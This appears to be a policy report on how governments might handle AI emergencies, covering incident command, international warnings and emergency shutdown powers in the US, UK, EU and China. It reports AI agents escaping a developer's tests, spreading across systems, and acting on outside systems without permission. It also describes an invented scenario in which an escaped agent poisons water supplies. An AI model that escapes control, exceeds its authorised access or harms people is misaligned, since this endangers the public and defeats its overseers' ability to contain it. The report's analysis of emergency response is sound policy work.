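### What governments did with the warnings

In April AISI advised organisations to install updates promptly, control access and keep good logs. That spring, American and British financial authorities warned banks. The June executive order gave CISA 30 days to issue binding instructions to civilian federal agencies, and told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. It also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for defence. The same month, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US warned that AI would transform cyber operations in months rather than years.

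Software companies did respond. The developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). It is less clear how many hospitals and water companies installed the fixes. A fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so an organisation that is slow to install it may be in more danger than before.

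The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result on the day AISI published it, telling organisations to take systems off the internet if they didn't need to be there and to install fixes "within hours (rather than days)". It said that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC considered it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, but added that the result did not prove they could reliably defeat any well-defended organisation.

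This advice was quick and sensible, but most organisations were not obliged to follow it. It could fail, as the alerts to NHS trusts did before WannaCry, unless regulators check whether essential services have acted on it and somebody pays for the work.

### Whether institutes can warn one another

Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. They have tested the same models together to see whether teams in different countries get the same results. In late 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that fits its work as a scientific forum. The network has published no procedure for passing on an urgent finding at night or for deciding who may see it.

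Confidentiality is the main obstacle to sharing between governments. A developer gives each institute access on its own terms, and the US order allows for nondisclosure requirements. Conner asks whether the American framework prevents models from being shared with other governments. It evidently did not stop OpenAI from giving GPT-6.2 Astra to the British before release, but it is still unclear whether American officials could send their own classified results to Japan or Kenya.

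The Five Eyes agencies already share secrets over secure channels. Six of the network's ten founding members are outside that alliance and may learn of a dangerous model only when somebody publishes a report. The network could agree on a short standard warning that names the capability and the recommended defence but leaves out the developer's secrets.

### Whether to give institutes a crisis role

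Institutes could help in a crisis because few other officials know how these models behave. Hugging Face's staff could not tell whose model was attacking them in July. An institute that had tested the likely models might have ruled some out, or told responders what the agents would probably try next. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that developers could share significantly more capable models with CAISI a few weeks before release, so that the government could identify threats and coordinate a response through existing channels, without new legal powers. The think tank fears that a regulator with power to block models would become a political tool.

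An institute without legal powers cannot order a cloud company to close an account, and one with 100 technical staff would struggle to staff nights and weekends without abandoning its testing. CAISI would find this even harder. Even the Tech Force, a federal scheme to recruit technical specialists, had hired only ten people by June, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

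Developers might also become less open. They give AISI unreleased models without safeguards partly because it cannot punish them. After the Fable 5 ban, an American company might reasonably wonder what CAISI's next finding would lead to. AISI also has a conflict of interest, because agents in its tests acted on outside systems without permission in 2026, and an institute should not lead the response to an incident it caused.

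Tests can also miss sudden jumps. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) noted that such jumps do not always require a new release. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. In a later AISI test, the same model beat Zero Energy in every completed run. The two tests may have defined "hardened" differently, and a router error in AISI's test helped the model, but a minister who had read only Irregular's result would have felt safer than AISI's result justified.

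Testers can also miss a capability by chance. If a model succeeds in one attempt in ten, testers who make ten attempts will see no success about 35 per cent of the time (0.9^10). Each attempt costs a few hundred dollars, so an attacker can afford to keep trying. A clean test result therefore shouldn't delay an emergency response when there are signs of a real attack.

Most of these objections apply to an institute that commands a response, and fewer apply to one that advises the agency in command. After the nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury in 2018, government scientists at Porton Down identified the substance while the police ran the investigation. AISI and CAISI could work similarly, keeping a few specialists always on call while another agency gives the orders. Their agreements with developers would need to cover emergencies, including how quickly a company must give the institutes access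 to a suspect model without its safeguards, and which responders may see the institutes' findings.

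## Who takes charge, at home and across borders

The police led the response in Salisbury because somebody had attempted murder. An AI emergency may have no such obvious leader. Suppose an AI agent gets into a water company's control system and raises the dose of a caustic chemical. The police would treat this as a crime, and the national cyber agency would treat it as an attack on a network. Once residents fell ill, health officials would treat it as a mass poisoning. If the agent had escaped from its developer's test, the event would also be a product failure. If it worked through servers that a foreign intelligence service had used before, ministers would want to know whether another state was responsible. These descriptions could all be reasonable for hours, and each suggests a different lead agency.

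### How the United States divides the work

PPD-41, the directive that President Obama signed in July 2016, avoids choosing a single leader for a cyber incident by giving each task its own:

| Task | Who leads | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Threat response | FBI | Investigating the attack, identifying the attacker and disrupting the attack |
| Asset response | CISA | Helping the victim protect and repair its systems, and finding others at risk |
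| Intelligence support | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Working out what the attacker wants and may do next |
| Keeping services running | The victim, if it is a private company | Restoring operations, and dealing with customers and regulators |

Whichever agency hears of an incident first should quickly tell the others, so in principle a victim needs to make only one call.

For a significant incident, the agencies can form a Unified Coordination Group made up of the three lead agencies, the department responsible for the affected industry and, where useful, the companies involved. The White House can order the group's formation, or two agencies can request it. In December 2020, the government formed a group within days of learning that hackers had tampered with software from SolarWinds, a company whose products many federal agencies used. The group's members keep their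 own powers and chains of command, so none of them can overrule the others. That would matter more if an AI agent were spreading by the hour than it did after SolarWinds, because the SolarWinds hackers were spies who had already been inside some networks for months.

PPD-41 also assumes that the attacker is separate from the people who can help. If a developer loses control of its own agent, the FBI may be investigating the company whose engineers CISA needs to question. An engineer who thinks the FBI is building a case will probably want a lawyer before explaining the logs.

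### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from several AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised to maintain internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and set up board committees to read the results, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. An auditor can check whether a company's controls work but does not direct the emergency response if they fail.

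Trump also signed an executive order that day directing federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

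Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI and handle the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and public interest groups. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

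Trump did not explain what powers the task force would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). That period ends on 12 February 2027. At its first meeting, the task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, but did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan. Part of its purpose is to prevent "overregulation", according to a press report summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

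The task force has nevertheless started to act like an emergency body. It ordered developers to report incidents after Anthropic disclosed several involving government systems, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). In November it discussed having critical industries report AI-powered attacks as well, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). The law behind much of the cyber information sharing between companies and the government is due to expire in December. If it does, companies will lose legal protections just as the White House is asking them to share more.

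None of the task force's four leaders runs an agency that handles civil emergencies. Defense One's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026) notes that an intelligence chief is an unusual choice to lead discussions of domestic technology policy. Clayton's office can help work out whether a foreign state is involved, but it does not repair water systems. The task force's main advantage is access to the president, who can quickly settle disputes between departments. It may need that access, because the Cabinet is "fiercely divided" over AI, according to Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026).

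CISA had no visible role in the task force at its launch, according to Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026), and was still absent a month later. Experts in Cybersecurity Dive's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) warned that this could harm the government's work with infrastructure operators. Those operators know CISA, which has spent years advising them and helping them after attacks.

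CISA still has other work on AI. It helped write the voluntary incident practices, which came out the day after the task force's first meeting, as Hoefer records. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* also lists it among the designers of the classified model tests. In June its acting director, Nick Andersen, said it was preparing a binding directive on AI-enabled cyber threats for federal agencies, according to Government Executive (2026). CISA therefore has duties in an AI emergency but, as far as the public knows, no seat in the group closest to the president.

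### One incident, hour by hour

The invented water incident shows how these arrangements might work together. It begins at 10 pm on a Friday, after an agent has escaped from a test at a Californian AI developer.

| Time | What happens | Who leads | Number of leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, 10 pm | Staff at a water company in Ohio see software raising the chemical dose and switch to manual control | The company | One |
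| 11 pm | The company calls the FBI, which tells CISA | FBI for the investigation, CISA for repairs | Two, with separate tasks |
| Saturday, 1 am | A water company in Indiana reports the same thing. The traffic comes from Dutch servers that foreign spies have used | FBI and CISA, with help from US intelligence | Two, with separate tasks |
| 3 am | Hospitals treat people with burned mouths and throats | State health officials for the patients, the FBI for the investigation | Two, whose aims may conflict |
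| 6 am | The developer realises that the agent is its own | Nobody clearly leads on dealing with the developer | None |
| 8 am | The developer says it has stopped the agent, but a Dutch cloud company finds another copy | Nobody clearly leads on finding every copy | None |
| 10 am | Reporters ask the White House who is in charge | The National Security Council's cyber group or the Super Intelligence Force | Two |

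The first five hours go well because the incident looks like an ordinary hack. At 3 am, however, health officials want to warn the public immediately, while investigators may want to avoid alerting the attacker. PPD-41 does not settle this dispute. An AI agent with no human behind it might not react to the warning, but nobody knows that yet. It would be sensible to agree in advance that a warning about drinking water always comes first.

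At 6 am the developer has too many places to call. It could use Michael's new reporting system, if it is ready, or contact the FBI, CISA or California's emergency office. Each recipient might reasonably assume another was dealing with the developer. CAISI's staff would be among the best people to question the developer's engineers, but no plan gives them that job.

The most dangerous gap is at 8 am, when the FBI is looking for a culprit and CISA is helping two water companies, but neither has the specific task of checking whether the developer's shutdown is complete. Shutdowns can be incomplete, as OpenAI's was in July when it missed a version. A short addition to the US cyber plan could name one official to track every known copy of an agent and decide when the search is over.

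The 10 am dispute would be the easiest to settle, because the president could choose between the two groups. The National Security Council's group has an established procedure for cyber incidents, and the Super Intelligence Force has closer ties to AI developers. Either could lead, but if both call the same company and cloud providers, those firms will waste time answering the same questions twice.

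### How Britain and China choose a leader

In Britain, Defra would lead the response to the water incident from the start, whatever caused the failure, because it is responsible for the water supply. The police would still investigate, and the NCSC would give technical advice. If it were unclear which department should lead, the Cabinet Office would decide.

A serious emergency also brings ministers and officials together in COBR, a crisis committee named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. It has no fixed membership, so Defra could meet with the health department, the police, intelligence officials and the water companies' regulator. The lead department's minister usually chairs, but the prime minister or a minister from another department can chair instead. Amber Rudd, then home secretary, chaired COBR after WannaCry, although the worst disruption was in hospitals.

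COBR would probably have resolved the 3 am dispute faster than the American system, because the people who disagreed would have been in a meeting with a minister who could decide. But COBR has no legal powers of its own, and each department still has to carry out its part. COBR also depends on senior politicians treating the emergency as urgent. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, attended none of its first five meetings on COVID-19 in early 2020.

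Lead departments can also lack the relevant expertise. Defra knows how to deliver bottled water to a town, but it has no reason to know how an AI developer tracks its agents. Hallett's proposal to stop using lead departments for emergencies that affect the whole of society is strongest if the agent moves from water to hospitals and banks. The Cabinet Office, which runs COBR, is due to take over AI policy and could then lead the response without having to learn the subject during the emergency.

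China has a more centralised system, although local governments still handle most ordinary emergencies. The Communist Party's leadership directs the response to the largest ones through the State Council, the country's cabinet. Rules in force since November 2025 require operators of critical infrastructure to report a serious cyber incident within an hour. For the gravest incidents, the authority that receives the report must pass it to the national internet regulator within another half hour.

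Central control also makes it easier to mobilise companies and officials for one task. Once China's leaders decided to contain COVID-19 in Wuhan, they sealed off the city of 11 million people on 23 January 2020. Before that, the same system had slowed the flow of information. Police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the disease, and Wuhan's mayor later said that he had needed authorisation to tell the public about the outbreak. Officials who expect punishment for bad news, or for speaking too early, may also delay reporting an AI emergency.

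The American system is probably best at investigating an unfamiliar attack, because the FBI, the NSA and CISA have more technical resources than their British counterparts, and because victims can speak publicly without permission. Britain is better at assigning responsibility for dealing with the consequences, and China is better at carrying out decisions once its leaders have made them. In an AI emergency that lasted only a day, whichever system learned of it first would have the advantage, and none of the three can be confident of being first.

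### Calling another country

At 8 am on Saturday, American officials would need help from the Netherlands, and they already have ways to get some. The Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, requires its members to keep a contact point available at all hours, so the FBI could ask the Dutch police to preserve the cloud company's logs. CISA could call the Dutch cyber agency about the agent. More than 100 countries have also listed contacts in a United Nations directory for cyber incidents, which has operated since 2024.

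These channels are better suited to a request about a particular computer than to an agent that has spread through ten countries, some of which don't trust one another. China and Russia are not members of the Budapest Convention. The international network of AI institutes has published no procedure for urgent calls. A health ministry, a cyber agency and an AI institute in the same country might each receive a different account of the incident from abroad.

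No treaty gives anyone the power to declare an international AI emergency. Diseases and nuclear accidents have clearer rules:

| | WHO's International Health Regulations | 1986 nuclear notification convention | AI emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the process | A health event that might become an international emergency | A release of radioactive material that could affect safety in another country | No agreed trigger |
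| Who must notify | The affected country's government | The government of the country where the accident happened | Nobody, under any worldwide agreement |
| Deadline | 48 hours to assess the event, then 24 hours to notify | Immediately | None |
| Who declares an emergency | WHO's director-general, after advice from an expert committee | Nobody | Nobody |
| Penalty for silence | None | None | None |

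The Soviet Union's silence after the Chernobyl disaster led governments to write the nuclear convention. The reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant, detected radiation that had not come from their own reactors, and the Soviet government announced the accident that evening. Governments adopted the convention five months later. It requires a country to report the time, place and nature of an accident to the countries it might affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members must keep contact points available at all times.

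The WHO takes longer because it has to make a judgement about the whole world. Its expert committee on COVID-19 met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and could not agree on whether the outbreak was an international emergency. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one on 30 January, after the committee met again. Governments could ignore the advice that came with the declaration, and many did little for several weeks.

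### Adapting these rules to AI

The nuclear convention is the better model for the first hours of an AI emergency, because a government can warn others without waiting for an international committee to vote. The duty to warn could apply when an AI agent has acted without authorisation on systems in another country and its operator cannot show that it is under control. The first message would need to cover only the systems the agent has reached, how it gets in and whom to call. Under this rule, once OpenAI told the US government about its discovery of 20 July 2026, the government would have had to notify any other country where the agents had reached a system. The agents' earlier takeover of a service inside OpenAI would not have required a warning.

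The health regulations let the WHO act on unofficial reports and ask a government to confirm them, a useful power with no equivalent in the nuclear convention. On 31 December 2019 the WHO picked up a public notice about pneumonia cases in Wuhan. It asked China for information the next day, and China replied on 3 January. An AI body with a similar right could take a report from a victim such as Hugging Face and ask several governments whether their developers recognised the attack. As at Forsmark, those affected may notice before the source admits anything, but in an AI emergency the developer may not know that it is the source.

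Radioactive material is easier to identify than an AI agent's activity. After the Chernobyl accident, Sweden could measure the fallout, and analysis of the particles showed that it came from a reactor. A company under attack might find only stolen passwords and traffic from a rented server, which may not show whether an AI agent was involved. Any agreement would therefore need to let countries send early notices that later prove wrong, without treating them as accusations.

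Chatham House proposes several ways to prepare without waiting for a full treaty. Governments could agree on "red lines", such as AI helping to design a biological weapon, and attach a reporting protocol to each. They could also draft agreements now that settle the scope and main obligations but leave parts for negotiators to adapt to the crisis. Technical experts from allied AI institutes could form rapid-response teams to diagnose a threat and help contain it, much as the WHO sends medical experts to outbreaks. Chatham House thinks the network of institutes is most likely to host these teams, perhaps starting with countries that already share intelligence.

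It also recommends emergency back-channels between governments, modeled on the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline between Washington and Beijing may be the most valuable of these. Allies would probably call each other anyway, but two rivals could easily mistake an escaped agent for an attack. If an American developer's agent entered a Chinese power company's network, a prompt call with technical evidence might stop China from retaliating. China would have good reason to doubt the call, so experts on both sides should agree in advance what evidence each would accept.

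Negotiating such rules at the UN would help governments agree on common terms, but Chatham House expects discussions there to be too slow to direct a response. Secrecy will also limit any agreement. The 1986 convention lets governments choose whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons, and they would probably demand a similar exemption for military AI. The United States, where several leading AI developers are based, left the WHO in January 2026, which suggests that it would be reluctant to let an international official decide when its companies had caused an emergency. It might accept a narrower duty to warn other governments, because it would receive their warnings in return.

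### A permanent AI lead or flexible coordination

A government could put one permanent official or agency in charge of every AI emergency. That would help most at the beginning, when nobody knows the cause. Developers, cloud companies and foreign governments would have a single number to call, and the people answering it would already know the companies' engineers. The same body would also be responsible for jobs that the US system leaves unassigned, such as tracking every copy of an agent. During WannaCry, NHS England needed more than five hours to take charge, and an AI agent could do a great deal in that time.

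Flexible coordination makes better use of what governments already know. Most of the harm from an AI emergency happens in water, health, finance or some other service that has its own experts. An AI agency would have to learn how each service works or rely on the existing departments. A water company may also have no idea that AI is involved, so if it must call one number for AI attacks and another for human ones, it has to settle the hardest question, whether AI is behind the attack, before it can get help. Creating a new agency can also weaken existing ones. The Federal Emergency Management Agency became part of the new Department of Homeland Security in 2003, and many critics partly blamed that reorganisation for its poor response to Hurricane Katrina two years later.

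Cilluffo and Sellers (2026) argue in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission* that giving the leader clear objectives, authority and accountability matters more than choosing between an AI "czar", a new force and existing agencies. They propose a compact under which developers would report serious incidents quickly, preserve the evidence and warn one another, so that an attacker whom one company removes cannot simply move to the next. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust also require companies to work with the government. Cilluffo and Sellers are right that a job title achieves little by itself, but a leader's authority is also of little use if agencies have to work out which of them has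 it after an emergency begins.

American rules on oil spills offer a compromise. The Coast Guard leads the federal response to coastal spills and the Environmental Protection Agency leads it inland, whoever owns the oil and whatever caused the spill. Governments could similarly decide in advance who leads on the first day of an AI emergency, based on what responders can see. The national cyber agency would lead if unauthorised software was acting in essential services, the health ministry if people were falling ill from an unknown agent or toxin, and the finance ministry if markets were failing. If two of these applied, as in the water incident, the plan would need to rank them. The first leader could hand over to a named person, at a recorded time, once the cause was clear.

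This would sometimes put the wrong agency in charge for a few hours, which is usually better than having nobody in charge. It would also require the US government to make CISA central to its planning again, since CISA would lead in the most likely case. A small permanent AI team could support whichever agency was leading, maintain contacts at AI companies and be responsible for finding every copy of an agent.

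## Emergency powers over AI systems

The agency leading the response to an AI emergency can ask a company to stop an AI agent, but it can order the company to do so only if a law allows it. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike. Within two months the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. A president who wanted to shut down a data centre would face the same objection, and so would look for a statute that allowed it.

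### What an American president could order today

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the president declare an emergency but does not define one. A declaration lets the president use powers in more than 100 other laws, but he must name the ones he intends to use. The declaration alone places no obligations on anyone. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can vote to end it sooner, but the president can veto the resolution, as Trump did in 2019 when Congress tried to end his emergency on the Mexican border.

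Of the four laws below, only the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and section 706 of the Communications Act require the president to declare or proclaim something before using them.

| Law | Trigger | What the government could order |
|---|---|---|
| IEEPA (1977) | A declared emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad | A cloud company must stop serving a foreign customer, or a foreign developer must stop doing business in the United States |
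| Defense Production Act (1950) | The president considers the order necessary for national defence, which includes protecting critical infrastructure | A company must put the government's orders first, or hand over information |
| Section 706 of the Communications Act (1934) | For wired networks, a proclaimed war or threat of war; for radio, also a public peril, disaster or other national emergency | A communications facility must close or come under government control |
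| Export controls | A risk to national security or foreign policy | A developer must get a licence before foreigners can have its model |

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the most powerful of these against a foreign attacker. In 2024 the Commerce Department used rules based on it to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States or updating it for existing customers. The ban may be the closest precedent for cutting Americans off from a dangerous AI product, although Kaspersky's customers had about 100 days to switch.

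Courts have limited IEEPA in two ways that matter for AI. In 2020 two federal judges blocked the Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, partly because the law exempts "informational materials". An AI company could argue that published model weights also qualify. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that the president's power to "regulate" imports under IEEPA does not include imposing tariffs. The ruling leaves most of the powers in the table intact, because stopping a transaction is much closer to the law's wording than taxing one. But it is now riskier for a president to rely on a creative reading of an old emergency law.

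IEEPA is much weaker against a domestic accident. The July breach, for example, began in an American company's own tests, so the president would have struggled to identify the foreign threat the law requires.

The Defense Production Act works best when the government wants a company to do something. In March 2020, President Trump used it to order General Motors to make ventilators. In an AI emergency, the president could use it to get computing power for responders ahead of a cloud company's other customers. The Act also protects companies from liability for obeying, which could make a cloud company's lawyers less hesitant. In 2023, President Biden used the Act's information-gathering powers to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The Act is poorly suited to stopping an AI agent. A president could try to use its power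 to allocate scarce materials to keep chips from a particular developer, but Congress wrote that power for shortages. Courts have rarely had to rule on how far the Act extends, and Congress must periodically renew most of it.

Section 706 is even harder to apply to AI. Congress wrote it for radio stations and telegraph lines, and no court has settled whether it covers the internet or a data centre. Most data centres use fibre-optic cables, so a president would probably need to proclaim a threat of war to use it. Closing a network would also cut off everyone else who uses it, including the people trying to find the agent. The owner could demand compensation if the government took control.

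The government's most forceful action against a frontier model so far relied on export controls rather than these emergency powers. In June 2026, the Commerce Department issued a letter requiring export licences, which barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Such a letter can take effect immediately, and export law exempts it from most of the usual court review of agency decisions. But it doesn't stop Americans from using the model, and it has no effect on an agent that has escaped from a test in California.

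### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary laws, called emergency regulations, when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK, or when war or terrorism threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare includes deaths and the loss of water, money, communications or health services. The emergency must have begun or be about to begin. The regulations must also be necessary, proportionate and urgent, meaning that existing law would be too slow or too weak.

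An AI agent poisoning a town's water would easily meet these tests. Ministers could forbid a company to run the agent, or require a British data centre to disconnect it. These powers would not extend to servers abroad, and the maximum prison sentence for disobeying is three months, which might not deter a large foreign company.

The regulations expire after 30 days. Ministers must put them before Parliament as soon as they reasonably can, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Ministers can make new regulations after 30 days, but Parliament must approve those too. Courts can also strike down regulations that breach human rights law. Governments have been reluctant to use the Act, and during COVID-19 ministers relied on public health law and the new Coronavirus Act instead.

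Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict access to a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The procedure is better suited to dealing with a dangerous product than an emergency. The Commission can first evaluate the model and hold a "structured dialogue" with its developer. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond to a proposed measure, although the Commission can shorten this in urgent cases. The developer can then challenge the measure in the EU's courts, which can suspend it while they consider the case. The EU's rules for the largest online platforms include a crisis mechanism that lets the Commission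 require action for up to three months, but the AI Act has no equivalent for general-purpose models.

A recall also does little about open-weight models. The recall power covers models on the EU market, not internal prototypes like the one behind most of the July breach, so a recall would have been the wrong response even if the Commission had already had its enforcement powers in July.

### The proposals of November 2026

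Californian officials and members of Congress have proposed powers that would fit better. None of their proposals is law.

California's recommendations would let the state order the immediate shutdown of an AI system in an emergency. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote them with four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. Companies would have to develop shutdown procedures and have them verified, according to the Governor of California. Newsweek reports that the state envisages several layers of intervention instead of a single off switch. That is sensible, because an official with only one option may hesitate to use it. The governor's announcement gives the power to "the state" but does not specify which official would use it, what evidence that person would need, how long an order would last or when a court would review it. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement,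 in which a model designs its own successor without human input. A cap would be preventive, so officials would have to set it long before an emergency.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of their SAFE AI Act the day after California's announcement. It promises "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", along with due process for developers (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors' announcement sets no time limit for an order and names no court. A discussion draft followed within two weeks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the draft gives the power to the commerce secretary and would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The secretary could issue emergency orders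 almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the evaluators are among those delayed measures, the secretary could halt a model well before there were evaluators inside the company to advise on whether to do so.

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure. In the version of July 2026, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a developer's work on a frontier model, its release, or its use inside the company. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes two kinds of order:

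| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| Warning to the developer | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close | The developer can seek a fast administrative hearing on any order |
| Duration | 45 days | 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding |

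Every order must give its reasons and the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary must lift it once the developer has met them or the danger has passed. At the hearing, the secretary has to justify the order. The developer can then go to the federal district court in Washington, DC. Wilful violations of an order would be crimes, and each violation could cost up to $10 million per day, ten times the bill's maximum for failing to report an incident.

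A warning could come from the private auditors that the bill requires the largest developers to hire. An auditor that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the secretary. That is too long if an agent is copying itself. The bill could reasonably require the auditor to phone at once and send the paperwork later.

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Her version, like the SAFE AI Act and a Senate bill called the MONITOR Act, would let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three overrides stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would impose the strictest controls before release, by requiring approval for each advanced model.

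Congress has not decided which department should hold the power. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced days after OpenAI admitted its role in the July breach, would give it to the Department of Homeland Security, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Developers would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Commerce has CAISI's model testers, while Homeland Security has CISA and more experience with emergencies. Either department could work if it can reach the other's experts at night, when it may need to sign an order.

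### What experts thought of stricter laws

For the RAND study *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) surveyed 24 American experts in AI technology and policy about measures of this kind. In January and February 2025, the experts judged how desirable and how feasible 11 categories of legal and policy measures were. The study used the Delphi method, so the experts answered the same questions over three rounds and could reconsider in light of the group's answers.

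The experts were unsure about most of the categories and became more sceptical about feasibility as the rounds went on. They saw the most promise in voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. They saw the least in mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. They thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

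These results are a reason to doubt that a bill as broad as the SAFE AI Act will pass soon, but they are weak evidence against emergency powers. The study was about how to encourage developers to make a catastrophe less likely, not what an official should be able to do once an agent has escaped. It also took place more than a year before the July breach. Since then, members of both parties have sponsored bills with shutdown powers, which few of the 24 experts would probably have predicted. Their preference for disclosure is still relevant, because an official can't order a company to stop an agent the government doesn't know about.

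### Misuse, mistakes and conflicting orders

A president could realistically use a shutdown power to punish a company he dislikes. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon instead labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked that decision, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. The courts gave Anthropic some protection, but it had to sue in two places, and a smaller company might have given in.

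The export letter and the executive order of June 2026 raise a similar concern about executive discretion. Heath (2026) argues in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order relies on broad presidential discretion and tries to avoid both ordinary rule-making and accountability in court. ARI, an advocacy group that favours regulating AI, wants a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for pausing a model. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would partly address Heath's criticism by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A president could still restrict a model under another law by giving a different reason, such as espionage.

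A time limit is a weaker safeguard if the same official can renew the order. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and American presidents renewed it for more than four decades. Britain's law is stronger because Parliament has to approve the emergency regulations. For an AI order, a judge could give that approval without delaying the first response. American surveillance law has a similar arrangement. The attorney general can authorise emergency wiretaps of suspected spies but must apply to a court within seven days.

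Vague triggers make every other problem worse. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that the recent proposals assume somebody will recognise an imminent catastrophe. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and defines a catastrophic risk much as California's law does, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage. The thresholds are precise, but the secretary would still have to predict what an agent might do next, and a company could dispute that prediction for weeks. Governments should publish thresholds based on what an agent has already done, but keep their monitoring methods secret so that attackers cannot easily evade them.

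Shutting down a widely used model could also hurt people who depend on it. Parag Amin, a lawyer quoted by Newsweek, compares a compulsory kill switch to a fire extinguisher, but a shutdown could have effects far from the emergency, such as cutting off a hospital's scheduling software in another state. Compensation for a mistaken order would help companies but do little for a patient whose operation was cancelled. An order should therefore restrict as little as possible, for example by blocking a model's access to the internet or stopping a single test, without affecting other customers. The FRONTIER Act allows this because the secretary can restrict a model without suspending it.

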